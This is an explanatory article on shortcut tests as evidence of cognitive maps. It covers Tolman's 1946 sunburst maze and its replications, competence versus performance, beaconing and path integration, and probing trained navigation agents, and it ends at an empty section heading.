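# Competence versus Performance in Shortcut Tests of Agents

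## What is a shortcut test, and in what two ways can it mislead?

In a shortcut test, an experimenter trains an agent, which may be a rat, a person or a computer program, to reach a goal by a roundabout route, then opens a shorter route that the agent has never used and records whether the agent takes it. Psychologists in the 1940s used the test to find out whether animals learn the layout of a place or only a sequence of movements through it. Researchers in machine learning now give versions of it to neural networks that have learned to navigate by trial and error.

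The test is meant to detect a map, often called a "cognitive map". In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) define this as an animal's internal representation of places and how they relate to one another, which stays the same wherever the animal is. An agent with such a representation can work out routes it has never travelled. It is unsafe to conclude from this that a pass proves there is a map or that a failure proves there is none, though many researchers have done so.

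### The test, step by step

Suppose food lies 40 metres east and 30 metres north of a starting platform. During training, the only open route is a 70-metre corridor that runs 40 metres east and then 30 metres north. The agent repeats the trip until it no longer hesitates. The experimenter then blocks or lengthens the corridor and opens a dozen new passages around the platform. One of them points straight at the food and is 50 metres long, by Pythagoras' theorem. The agent goes back to the platform, and the experimenter notes which passage it commits to. An agent that chose at random would pick the direct passage about one time in twelve, so the experimenter tests many agents and compares how often they pick it with that rate.

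Shortcut tests differ in whether the old route is blocked or left open. If the experimenter only blocks it and the agent must find another way, the experiment is a detour test, and many well-known experiments are both detour and shortcut tests. If the old route stays open, the agent has no need to change its habits. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish complained in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (1946) that earlier experiments of this kind had mainly tested whether rats noticed the new path. Two of the earlier experimenters had concluded that a rat's choice depended on how fast it was running when it reached the junction, which has little to do with what it knew about the maze.

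The test was meant to refute the theory that a rat in a maze learns a chain of responses, in which the sight of the corridor triggers running, the corner triggers a left turn, and so on until the rat reaches the food. Such a chain explains ordinary maze learning, but it contains no response to passages that did not exist during training. An animal that knew the food only as the end of the old path would therefore be "helpless", as Tolman and colleagues put it, once that path was blocked. An animal that had learned where the food lay in relation to the platform could still choose the right direction. The two theories, which had been hard to tell apart, thus predicted different behaviour in this test.

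Tolman and colleagues even defined expectation in terms of the test. To say that a rat expects food at a location, they proposed, is to say that it will take the path leading directly there when five conditions hold: it is hungry, it has been trained on a path, it is now on that path, the path is blocked, and other paths lead away, including the direct one. On this definition the test cannot give a wrong answer, because passing it is what "expecting food" means. The test can be wrong only if "map" refers to something inside the agent that may or may not produce the choice, as it does in the definition that Duvelle and Grieves use. The hunger condition already suggests this distinction, because a well-fed rat may not move at all, and Tolman and colleagues did not want to conclude that it did not know where the food was.

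Researchers still infer cognitive maps from shortcuts. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites the shortcuts of Tolman's rats as a demonstration of cognitive maps. *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* supports the same inference with controls that separate the use of landmarks from path integration, in which an animal adds up its own movements to keep a running estimate of the direction and distance to a place.

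### Competence and performance

The terms for how a shortcut test can mislead come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. Memory limits, distraction and slips affect what people say, so performance would mirror competence only in an idealised speaker free of them. One of Chomsky's examples is the sentence "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up". Most speakers would avoid such a clumsy sentence, but the rules of English give it an interpretation just as they do when "up" stands next to "called".

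*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines, drawing on research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that float without support than at objects resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall and that poor motor control hides this expectation. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one sign language instead. It learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which strengthened the case for a real difference in competence. In both examples, researchers changed the conditions that might have hidden the knowledge and then tested for it again.

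Performance can overstate or understate competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate this with one student who cheats and passes an exam without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions avoid the word "knowledge", which some readers would reserve for people. Describing competence as knowledge or as computational capacity usually leads to the same conclusion, but the two can differ for an agent that holds a map and never uses it. Whether that counts as competence is disputed.

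In a shortcut test the competence in question is a map and the performance is the choice of route. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Takes the shortcut (pass) | Does not take it (fail) |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds a map** | Correct verdict, if the map guided the choice | False negative |
| **Holds no map** | False positive | Correct verdict |

The cheating student corresponds to the false positive, in which an agent passes without relying on a map. The simplest way to do this is beaconing, which is moving towards a cue at or near the goal and requires no knowledge of the layout. If a lamp hangs over the food and is visible from the platform, an agent that walks towards lamps will choose the 50-metre passage. An agent that has a map might also walk towards the lamp without using it. That pass is a false positive too, even though someone who concluded "this agent has a map" would happen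 to be right.

The anxious student corresponds to the false negative, in which an agent that has a map fails the test. It may not have noticed the new opening, may have a strong habit of taking the old route, or may not want the food. Millière and Rathkopf call such influences auxiliary factors, meaning causes of failure that are not part of the competence being tested. Their example from animal research is the mirror test, in which an animal that recognises itself may still ignore a mark on its body because the mark does not bother it.

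How far a result can be trusted depends on how common both errors are. In an invented example, 50 of 100 agents hold a map. Of those 50, 30 pass the test, and 15 of the other 50 pass by other means. So 30 of the 45 passes come from agents with a map, but so do 20 of the 55 failures. A researcher who took every failure to mean that the agent had no map would be wrong more than a third of the time. Researchers cannot estimate these rates from behaviour alone, and need some other evidence about which agents hold maps.

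Millière and Rathkopf observe that people working on language models use the distinction between competence and performance almost entirely to warn that success may not reflect competence, and seldom ask whether a failure hides it. They suspect that the motive is a reasonable wish to avoid attributing human abilities to machines. The history of shortcut tests does not justify this imbalance, since the original argument used failure as evidence as readily as success.

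### Inside a trained navigation agent

With an artificial agent, evidence other than behaviour is available, because its internal parts are open to inspection. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent small enough to describe completely. It moves through a square simulated arena towards an invisible target in the top right corner, at the end of a corridor that runs along the top edge. A wall in the centre of that corridor is sometimes closed and pink and sometimes open, and the opening is the shortcut. (The agents met the open shortcut during training, some often and some rarely, so this is a looser test than one with a wholly unused route.)

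At each step, the agent observes its surroundings along twelve sight lines that fan out from its position. Each line returns the distance to the nearest wall and that wall's colour, and the full observation has 36 numbers. These numbers pass through layers of 64 simple units, called nodes. One layer is recurrent, meaning that its activity depends on both the current observation and its own activity one step earlier. This layer is the agent's memory. Without it, the agent would have to respond identically to two places that look alike.

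The network then splits in two. One branch is the policy, the part that turns observations and memory into actions. It gives a probability to each of four actions: turn left, turn right, move forward or stay put. The other branch produces a value estimate, a single number that predicts how much reward is still to come. Future reward counts for less the later it arrives. If the reward at step *t* is *r*<sub>t</sub>, the quantity to predict is

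*G*<sub>t</sub> = *r*<sub>t+1</sub> + γ*r*<sub>t+2</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>t+3</sub> + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Liu and Borisyuk's agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 at every other step, and each attempt ends after 200 steps. Training starts with random connection weights, so the agent moves randomly and has no reward to learn from until it first reaches the target by chance. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make actions more probable if they led to more reward than the value branch predicted, and less probable if they led to less. Discounting favours short routes. With γ at 0.99, for example, a target 20 steps away is worth about 0.83 and one 60 steps away about 0.55. The agent isn't rewarded for forming a map. If it forms one, that is because the map helped it collect reward sooner, and it may instead learn a habit that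 collects nearly as much.

Such an agent can store knowledge of a layout in its weights or in its memory. The weights change only during training and can absorb the layout of an arena that the agent has visited thousands of times. The memory is reset at the start of each attempt and can hold only what the agent has picked up since then. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) shows the importance of this difference with an agent trained in a single building with fixed coordinates. The agent memorised the shortest paths there and reached every goal in that building, but none in a new one. Agents trained across many buildings, with coordinates that changed on every trip, could not rely on memorised paths.

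### Probes and interventions

A researcher can record the activity of every node, but can't see a floor plan just by looking at the resulting 64 or 3,000 numbers. Researchers usually interpret them with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property, such as the agent's position or the layout of the walls, from the agent's internal activity. The simplest probes multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and check whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Wijmans and colleagues used one of these on agents that had no sense of touch. They froze the agent's own weights and trained the probe to predict, from the agent's memory after each action, whether the agent had just hit something. The probe was right 98% of the time on data it had not been trained on, where guessing would have scored 50%.

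Information is decodable if a probe can read it. Van Duijn and colleagues give two reasons for caution about decodability. A powerful probe may learn to compute the information itself instead of finding it in the agent, and an agent may carry information that it never uses. The second reason matters most for shortcut tests, because a probe might recover the open passage from the memory of an agent whose policy ignores that part of the memory.

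Testing whether an agent uses the information it encodes requires an intervention, a deliberate change to its internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves, without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could recover the position of the pieces from its activity. When researchers altered the activity to encode a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The equivalent in a navigation agent would be to change "closed" to "open" in its memory, leave its sensory input unchanged, and see whether it heads for the gap.

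Artificial agents are much easier to control and record from than rats. An experimenter can darken a room, but smells, sounds and the direction of the home cage may still guide a rat. Wijmans and colleagues gave their agents only a sense of their own movement, which ruled out landmarks and scent trails as possible explanations from the start. According to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, neuroscientists can record only some neurons for a limited number of stimuli, while it is not unusual to record every neuron in an artificial network for millions of stimuli.

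Repetition may be the least obvious advantage. An animal can meet a new passage for the first time only once, and what it does there changes what it knows on the next trial. Liu and Borisyuk froze copies of their agents at 36 points during training and ran each copy from the same 50 starting positions, once with the shortcut closed and once with it open. A frozen copy learns nothing from the test, so a researcher can repeat the same first encounter, changing one wall, cue or memory each time.

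## What happened when animals and people were given shortcut tests?

### The sunburst maze

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish published the best-known shortcut test in 1946. Psychologists call it the sunburst maze because its arms fan out like rays. Duvelle and Grieves have reconstructed the experiment in detail, along with the published attempts to repeat it. The 56 female rats came from two strains, one bred to make few errors in a complicated maze ("bright" rats) and the other bred to make many ("dull" rats). All of them had just spent 18 days learning the complicated maze.

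The rats learned to cross a central platform and follow a raised runway that turned left, right and right again before a long final stretch to the food. A desk lamp behind the food shone down this last stretch and was the only light in the room. Each rat made just five full runs. The experimenters then removed the food box, blocked the runway a short way beyond the platform and set out 18 new arms, 10 degrees apart. Arm 6 led almost exactly to where the food had been.

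Each rat had one test, lasting up to six minutes. A choice counted only when the rat ran to the end of an arm, 1.83 metres from the platform, so rats could and did look into many arms before choosing. Every rat tried the blocked runway first. Every rat that chose had also walked around the edge of the platform at least once and tried more than one other arm. The average choice took 3 minutes 28 seconds, and the fastest took 85 seconds. Three rats never chose. Arm 6 was the most popular, taken by 19 of the other 53 rats (36%), followed by arm 1, the outermost arm on the food's side, with nine.

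The scoring makes the 36% hard to interpret. The room was too small for all 18 arms at full length, so the six on the far left were shorter. The experimenters left these six out of the count, apparently after seeing the results, and if a rat ran down one of them, they recorded its second choice instead. All six pointed away from the food, so this procedure moved choices towards the food's side of the maze. It probably doesn't explain the whole preference for arm 6, since 19 of the 53 rats were recorded as choosing it and chance would have put only four or five there. But nobody knows how many of the 19 were on their second choice.

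Duvelle and Grieves also think that such long hesitation is hard to reconcile with a well-formed map that guides a quick inference. This objection is weaker, because a rat that finds its usual path blocked and its surroundings rebuilt has good reason to look around first, whatever it knows. More importantly, the delay gave the rats time to compare the views down different arms, which bears on the question of the lamp.

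### Eighty years of replications

Duvelle and Grieves collected 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people from 13 published studies, including the original. They classified each experiment by the kind of maze arm its subjects chose most often, if they chose it more often than expected by chance.

| Preferred arm | Share of the 47 experiments |
|---|---|
| Next to the blocked training path | 32% |
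| No arm above chance | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| An arm with no notable feature | 13% |
| An arm singled out by a visual cue, such as a light | 6% |
| An outermost arm | 6% |

To work out what chance would predict, they had a computer distribute the same number of choices at random over the available arms, 1,000 times for each experiment. This gave an average share for each arm and a standard deviation, which measures how much the share varies from one random run to the next. They then calculated

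*z* = (observed share − average random share) / standard deviation

and counted a preference only if *z* was above 1.96. With 53 choices and 12 arms, as in 1946, the random shares average 8.3% and have a standard deviation of about 3.8 percentage points, so an arm needs roughly 16% of the choices to qualify. Arm 6 was about seven standard deviations above chance. Arm 1, with 17%, also qualified, although Tolman and colleagues had dismissed its popularity as an artefact of the apparatus.

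Some arms belonged to two categories, and sometimes two categories tied. In both cases Duvelle and Grieves gave priority to the shortcut, so they counted an experiment as a success even when equal numbers took the shortcut and an adjacent arm. They acknowledge that this rule favours shortcuts. Publication bias probably does too, because journals are less likely to print failures. The 17% amounts to only eight experiments, including the original, and the true rate may well be lower.

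The other positive results are weak. One came from four blind rats, which may have relied on path integration. Another came from a maze in which the shortcut was also next to the training path, and a second experiment in the same study did not reproduce the result. The rest came from people, whose choices depended heavily on a light. None of the six studies published in the 20 years after the original study found a preference for the shortcut, though two of them closely copied its apparatus and training schedule.

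Duvelle and Grieves considered several possible explanations for this gap, including the rats' strain, sex and eyesight, the amount of training and the scent trails on the arms, but none accounts for it. No later team used Tolman's two strains, for instance, but Ritchie, who co-authored the original study, later tested rats bred from both and found no significant preference for the shortcut. A year after the sunburst experiment, in the same laboratory, Ritchie also found that rats in a plus-shaped maze were orienting towards their home cages, which stood in the room. Their performance changed dramatically when the cages were gone. Tolman and colleagues did not report where the cages stood during the sunburst test, so those rats may also have had their cages as a cue.

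Most rats instead took an arm beside the blocked path. Carolyn Harley, who ran a smaller sunburst maze in the 1970s, reported that over 90% of 126 normal rats chose one of the two adjacent arms. In another team's circular maze, rats preferred the adjacent arms even though these led away from the food. The psychologist David Olton argued that this could be sensible, because an animal that finds its route blocked might try to rejoin it beyond the obstruction. If so, many of these failures would be false negatives, since the animal would be using its knowledge of the layout to get back to a route it trusts. But in most sunburst mazes one adjacent arm is more likely than the other to cross the old route, and Duvelle and Grieves found no preference for that arm across the experiments. They think the rats were more likely repeating a learned response of leaving the platform in a particular direction.

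The experiments in which the animals showed no preference are harder to interpret. Taking a shortcut is good evidence of a map only if the shortcut is new to the animal, but new surroundings make rodents anxious or set them exploring. A rat in either state may not be looking for food. In one replication, 53% of the rats made no final choice. In another, the rats urinated and defecated more during the test than during training, which is a sign of fear. Such failures are very weak evidence of what the rats had learned. Duvelle and Grieves cite an earlier experiment by Grieves and Paul Dudchenko in which rats failed to take a novel shortcut but did take one they had experienced before.

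Few readers seem to know about the replications. By May 2025 the 1946 paper had 191 citations and the most-cited replication had 70, while Tolman's 1948 article, which made the experiment famous, had 4,284. *Understanding Differences in Wayfinding Strategies* (Hegarty, He and colleagues, 2021) still presents the original result as an early demonstration that animals use mental representations to guide their behaviour, without mentioning that others failed to reproduce it.

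### The lamp and the honeybees

The standard criticism of the 1946 experiment is that the rats could have passed by beaconing towards the light at the goal. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, whose 1978 book revived the theory of cognitive maps, wrote that the light made a strong conclusion about place learning "impossible". Tolman and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They argued that the lamp's reflector faced the last stretch of the training path, so no arm in the test offered a head-on view of the light. They also argued that rats running towards the light should also have chosen arms 5 and 7, on either side of the shortcut, and these rats did not. Duvelle and Grieves find neither argument conclusive, because it is unclear how bright the lamp looked from each arm. A rat with three minutes to explore could have picked the arm whose view best matched the one it remembered.

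Later experimenters tested the criticism by moving the lamp. Two teams trained rats with a lamp above the food or on the opposite side of the maze, then moved it before the test. The rats chose the arms leading to the lamp no more often than expected by chance. In the circular maze, one arm led straight to both the light and where the food had been, and most rats went the other way. Across all 47 experiments, only people preferred arms that led towards a light.

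These results make it less likely that Tolman's rats were just walking to the lamp (beaconing), but they can't rule it out. The rats in these replications did not take the shortcut either, so their behaviour is poor evidence about why 19 rats took arm 6 in 1946. Rats can also depend heavily on a light when it is the only distant cue. In one experiment, they ran off the edge of a maze after the experimenter moved the light. Tolman and colleagues did not test any rats with the lamp away from the goal, which could have settled the matter.

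People do seem to use the light. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, had 60 people explore a virtual copy of the maze through a headset, looking for a packet of crisps. Walls more than four metres high hid everything except a light above the goal. Each person made seven training trips before one test. For one group of 20, the light stayed in place, and their median choice fell between arms 6 and 7, very close to the direct route. A second group, which had only diffuse lighting throughout, showed no preference for the shortcut, and their median choice was arm 9, right beside the blocked path.

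Wilson and Wilson conclude that the light served as a beacon, but the third group's results complicate this. For this group, the light moved to the opposite side of the maze before the test. If they had simply been walking towards it, their choices should have shifted to arm 14, but the median was again arm 9. Even in the first group, more people chose arm 6, which led to the goal, than arm 5, which led to the light. People may have used the light as a landmark to work out where the goal was, and become disoriented when it moved.

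The evidence for beaconing is stronger in Doner, Zheng and colleagues (2023), *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning involving path choices*. In three experiments with a virtual sunburst maze, people either kept to the route they had learned or headed for the light. Adding distant landmarks made almost no difference, nor did letting people walk on a treadmill so that they could feel their own movements. Duvelle and Grieves say that people in both studies followed the light when it moved, but that description fits Doner and colleagues' study much better than Wilson and Wilson's.

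A clearer false positive comes from honeybees. In 1986 the biologist James Gould reported that bees flew novel shortcuts between two feeding sites, and the experiment became influential as evidence that insects have maps. According to Duvelle and Grieves, several later teams could not reproduce the result unless prominent landmarks at one site were visible from the other. In this case researchers compared conditions with and without the cue, and the shortcuts depended on it, as beaconing predicts. (Beaconing is one of several simpler explanations for apparent shortcuts that Andrew Bennett reviewed in 1996.)

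### What those who failed still knew

Wilson and Wilson also measured people's knowledge of the maze separately from their choice of arm. After the test, they returned each person to the training maze, asked them to walk to the centre and point towards the crisps, and then had them draw a plan of the maze on paper.

All three groups pointed about equally well, with average errors of 32 degrees under diffuse lighting, 33 with the stable light and 26 with the moved light. Random pointing would give an average error of 90 degrees. The group that tended towards the shortcut therefore knew the direction of the goal no better than the other groups. A rater who did not know which group each drawing of the maze came from gave most drawings four points out of five, and each group's median was four. How well people drew the maze had almost no correlation with which arm they chose.

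Many of these people may have had a usable map and not acted on it. Wilson and Wilson prefer the explanation that people worked out the plan only when asked, and that something else had guided their choice. We can't tell from their experiment which explanation is right, because people pointed and drew only after making the choice and visiting the training maze again.

The measures were also rather coarse. The arms were only 10 degrees apart, so an error of 30 degrees was enough to send someone three arms away from the shortcut. Many people drew the last corridor too short, which moved the goal towards the blocked path, and most of them went roughly that way. They may have been following a mental map that was wrong. Wilson and Wilson reply that people who drew better maps did not make better choices, but 62% of the drawings had the same score, which would make a correlation hard to detect.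 The study does show that a person can fail to take the shortcut and still know a good deal about the layout.

Each head-direction cell in a rat's brain fires when the rat faces a particular direction, wherever it is. Dudchenko, Wood and Smith (2019), in *A new perspective on the head direction cell system and spatial behavior*, liken these cells to a compass that takes its bearings from familiar landmarks instead of a magnetic field. In 2004 Gary Muir and Jeffrey Taube recorded them in four rats running a smaller sunburst maze with eight arms. The rats chose the direct arm once in 16 test sessions, where guessing would have produced about two successes. Yet the cells' preferred directions shifted by less than one degree on average between training and test. They were as stable in a rat that made seven wrong choices first as in the rat that took the shortcut at once. *Solving the detour problem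 in navigation*, a review of research on blocked routes, also reports that Muir and Taube found no relationship between the stability of the signal and the choice of a good new path.

The recordings show that rebuilding the maze did not turn the rats' sense of direction by 90 degrees. This rules out the explanation that a rat knew exactly where the food was but ran down the wrong arm because of such a turn. To choose the direct arm, though, a rat with a stable sense of direction also needs to know where the food is in relation to the platform, just as a hiker with a working compass needs to know that a village lies to the north-east to walk there.

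That kind of knowledge is thought to depend on different cells, the place cells of the hippocampus, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular location. Duvelle and Grieves know of no study that has recorded place cells in a sunburst maze. They expect the cells would change their firing patterns when the new arms appeared, as they often do when the shape of a place changes. If so, a rat could have had a good map of the training maze but no usable map of the test maze. Muir and Taube's experiment is therefore weaker evidence of a false negative than it first appears, because it shows that the rats had one ability a shortcut requires but not whether they had the others.

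Harley tried to test the role of the hippocampus directly. Rats that lost it before training spread their choices evenly over the arms, while rats that lost it after training still chose the shortcut more often than chance. The hippocampus may therefore build the map but not be needed to act on it. However, the shortcut in Harley's maze was also an adjacent arm. In the first experiment 12 of 17 rats took it, but in the second only 15 of 34 did, and most of the others took the adjacent arm on the other side. The second group had also encountered the sunburst arms once before their operation. The lesions may have affected a habit of going to adjacent arms, in which case the results would have no bearing on maps.

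### Telling people to take the shortest route

A simpler way to separate ability from preference is to ask people to take the shortcut. Researchers have done this in the Dual Solution Paradigm, a virtual maze that people can solve either by following a familiar route or by finding a shorter one. The Hegarty Lab at the University of California, Santa Barbara, which maintains a widely used version, traces it to a 2011 study by Marchette, Bakker and Shelton. (Researchers have since trained artificial agents on a version of it too.)

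Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues (2023), in *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, describe the procedure. People first follow red arrows along a winding route past 12 landmarks, such as a bicycle and a stepladder, five times. They can see the openings to other corridors but can't enter them. Then they start at one landmark and have 40 seconds to reach another by any route. The usual score is

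shortcut index = trials solved by a shortcut / trials on which the person reached the goal

and it ranges from 0, for someone who never takes a shortcut, to 1, for someone who always does. Most people fall somewhere in between.

A low score could mean that someone never learned the layout or that they prefer a route they know. Boone, Maghen and Hegarty (2019), in *Instructions matter*, explicitly treated the first as a difference in competence and the second as a difference in performance. In their first experiment, each person navigated under two instructions, "go to the goal" and then "take the shortest path to the goal". People took more shortcuts when told to take the shortest path. Because they might have improved with practice, a second experiment kept one group on each instruction for both sessions. Practice did not account for the difference. Men took more shortcuts than women under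 both instructions.

This is the best evidence of false negatives in people. The instruction contained no information about where anything was, so people must have found the additional shortcuts using knowledge they already had or could work out from what they had learned. With the ordinary instruction, an experimenter would have counted those trips as failures to find a shortcut. The instruction may also have helped by implying that the unexplored corridors were open. Hegarty and colleagues point out that a participant who has never walked through the middle of the maze can't be sure the way is clear.

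In one reported experiment, people who had cycled for two hours beforehand took more shortcuts than a comparison group. Walking further in a desktop maze takes almost no effort, so people have little reason to risk an unknown corridor, but tired people may be more inclined to look for a shorter way. In a preliminary outdoor study, where the extra distance was real, 27 young adults took shortcuts more often than people usually do on a screen, without being told to.

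Preference doesn't explain every low score, however. Lancia and colleagues reanalysed the data from Boone's experiments, assuming that following the learned route required no new information and measuring how much a person would need to depart from it. They then compared each trip with the shortest one possible for the same amount of departure. People told to take shortcuts departed further from the learned route and travelled shorter distances than people told only to reach the goal, but they achieved the shortest possible trip less often. Many could improve on the familiar route when asked but could not find the best one.

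This task may also require less than the sunburst maze does. He, Boone and Hegarty (2023), in *Measuring configural spatial knowledge*, asked 57 people in a desktop maze and 48 in a walk-through virtual maze to take the shortest path and, separately, to point towards unseen landmarks. The participants fell into two groups, both of which found efficient routes. One group also pointed accurately, and its pointing and route scores were correlated, while the other pointed more or less at random.

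The second group may have learned a graph, a record of which places connect to which, with at most rough distances and angles. With a graph, a person can plan a new trip through corridors whose connections they have seen or can guess. A graph would count as a map under a broad definition, but it is little help in a sunburst maze, where the arms are all new and only the direction of the goal distinguishes the right one. A person could therefore pass one shortcut test and fail the other with the same knowledge.

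Duvelle and Grieves therefore conclude only that training an animal in one maze and testing it in a different one is a poor way to demonstrate map-based shortcuts, and that nobody should cite the 1946 experiment as proof of one. They do not conclude that rats lack cognitive maps. The case for those maps rests on other behavioural experiments, theory and studies of the brain. Among the brain evidence, Dudchenko and colleagues summarise the finding that damage to the hippocampus severely impairs animals on a wide range of spatial tasks.

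## How can an agent without a map pass?

A honeybee that can see the landmarks at its next feeding site needs no map to fly straight there. *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps* (Bennett, 1996) builds a general argument on cases like this. Tolman, and later O'Keefe and Nadel, described a cognitive map as a powerful memory of landmarks that makes novel shortcuts possible. A shortcut is therefore evidence of a map only if nothing simpler could have produced it, and Bennett listed three simpler explanations. The route may not have been new, the animal may have used path integration, or it may have recognised familiar landmarks from a new angle and moved towards them.

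Bennett reviewed the published claims for insects, birds, rodents, primates and people, and found none that ruled out all three explanations. Even if the routes were new, no study had excluded both of the other explanations. Bennett concluded that nobody had shown that any animal has a map in this sense, and that researchers should stop using the term. Sherry (1996), in *Middle-Scale Navigation*, described this as "complete rejection" of the idea. The survey supports a weaker conclusion, because an experiment that fails to exclude path integration doesn't show that the animal used it. Thirty years later, Duvelle and Grieves still call the evidence for new shortcuts mixed.

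Part of the dispute is over what "cognitive map" means. The psychologist Charles Gallistel counts any representation of space in an animal's brain as a cognitive map, including a remembered series of landmarks. By that definition, every animal that finds its way has a map, so no shortcut test is needed.

### How each strategy works

In beaconing, the agent looks for the cue, turns to face it, moves forward and repeats these steps until it arrives. This works wherever the agent can see the cue, including places the agent has never been, which is why researchers argued so much about the lamp in the sunburst maze. It fails when something hides the cue or a wall blocks the way.

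An animal can also use a cue that is away from the goal. From a new starting point, it can walk to a landmark it knows from somewhere near the goal. Once it is back in familiar surroundings, it can find the goal as it did in training. Bennett applied this explanation to experiments by Nicole Chapuis and colleagues, which other researchers had cited as clear evidence of maps in dogs and hamsters. It also covers a famous study that Emil Menzel reported in 1973, in which chimpanzees were carried around a familiar enclosure while an experimenter hid food. When released, they collected the food by shortcuts instead of retracing the experimenter's route. Bennett agrees that this took an impressive memory, but each leg of the trip could have been a walk towards a landmark the animal recognised, followed by a search for smaller landmarks at the hiding place.

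Path integration needs no landmarks at all. In the example of the 70-metre corridor, an agent that keeps two running totals, metres east and metres north, reaches the food with the totals at (40, 30). Suppose it stores these as the goal, *g*, and resets its totals, *p*, to zero when it is back on the platform. The direction to take is then

*g* − *p* = (40, 30) − (0, 0) = (40, 30)

which points about 37 degrees north of east, straight down the new 50-metre passage. The agent has stored nothing about the corridor, its corner or its walls. Moving in the direction of *g* − *p* is called following a goal vector, and the vector can also come from outside: the honeybee's waggle dance communicates the direction and distance of food to other bees.

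Small errors in each movement add up, so the totals drift unless landmarks correct them. The method works well over short distances, and it is so widespread that Bennett advises assuming that most animals can use it to take shortcuts. It also explains how blindfolded volunteers in a common experiment can walk two sides of a triangle and then return along the third.

Artificial agents can benefit from path integration too. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find food and water and avoid predators in a simulated arena of 96 by 96 squares. The agents could see only a small area around them, and the layout was new in every episode. After exploring, they returned to remembered food patches by direct routes. Agents without a recurrent memory did much worse. Some agents were also trained to predict their position relative to their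 starting point. Removing this objective hurt performance in large arenas but not in small ones. This is consistent with agents depending on path integration over long distances, but it doesn't show whether they also represent the layout.

An animal can also combine vectors. In the "snapshot" model that Cartwright and Collett proposed in 1983 as a simpler alternative to the cognitive map, an animal stores panoramic views of places it knows, each with a vector towards a goal. Suppose a bee knows one feeding site 30 metres north of the hive and another 40 metres east of it. At the northern site it matches the view and retrieves the vector home, (0, −30). Adding the vector from the hive to the eastern site, (40, 0), gives (40, −30), a direct flight of 50 metres that the bee has never made. Bennett points out that Catherine Thinus-Blanc's definition of a map requires only that an animal work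 out a new vector, and adding two old ones would satisfy it. Her definition would therefore count as a map the same calculation that Cartwright and Collett's model offers as an alternative to one.

The remaining possibility is that the shortcut wasn't new to the agent. This is hard to rule out with wild animals, since someone would have had to follow them before the experiment. With artificial agents, the simulator can log every step, so it is easy to check whether an agent has used a particular passage before. But even an agent that hasn't used that passage has often practised on similar ones.

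### What PointGoal navigation gives away

In PointGoal navigation, a common task for artificial agents, the agent has to reach a point in an unfamiliar building, and the designers supply the goal vector. At every step, the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues received the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, all without error. They also received a signal when they were within half a metre of the goal. The simulator thus did the path integration for them, and subtracting their position from the goal's coordinates gave the straight-line direction.

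The test set left out trips on which the shortest route was less than 1.1 times the straight-line distance. This rule excludes a walk across an open room but allows an 11-metre route to a goal 10 metres away. On such a trip, an agent that heads for the goal and steps around whatever it hits will do well.

Roboticists have a name for this kind of behaviour. The Bug algorithm, which Lumelsky and Stepanov published in 1987, works as follows:

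1. Turn towards the goal and go straight.
2. On hitting a wall, turn left or right and follow the wall.
3. On reaching the other side of the obstacle, turn towards the goal again.

The hard part is choosing between left and right, because the wrong choice can lead to a long detour. Wijmans and colleagues removed this difficulty by giving their version of the algorithm an oracle that always indicated the better direction.

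| Agent | Trips that reached the goal | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Bug algorithm with oracle | 100% | 46.0 |
| Trained blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9 |
| Trained agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0 |

SPL (success weighted by path length) gives a failed trip a score of 0. A successful trip scores the shortest path's length divided by the length travelled, here multiplied by 100. If each agent's successful trips were all equally efficient, the Bug algorithm's paths would be a little over twice the shortest length and the blind agent's about one and a half times.

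The Bug algorithm reached every goal without a map, so a high success rate in this task is no evidence of one. But the difference in SPL rules out the explanation that the blind agent only heads for the goal and follows walls as the algorithm does. Even with perfect left-right choices, that strategy would have scored 17 points lower than the agent did.

Other strategies that don't use a map might still close the gap. An agent could leave a wall sooner than the algorithm does, or turn back after following one too far in the wrong direction. The blind agent had also trained in 483 scanned buildings, so it may have learned that corridors tend to be straight and that doorways interrupt walls. An agent could use this general knowledge of buildings without representing the one it is in. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that real houses have strong regularities in their layout.

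The agent also depended on memory. When its memory covered only the current step, it almost never reached the goal, even though it still received the goal vector. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, so the agent was clearly doing more than reacting to the vector. But the memory could have held a record of recent collisions and failed attempts rather than a map. The task doesn't require a long memory either, because the Bug algorithm can complete it with almost none, given some help from the oracle.

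Better senses may make a map even less necessary. Wijmans and colleagues found that agents with a depth camera took much shorter paths than the blind ones, but found no conclusive evidence of a decodable map in them. They suspect that maps emerge only when the task has no "trivial" solutions.

### Agents with grid-like units

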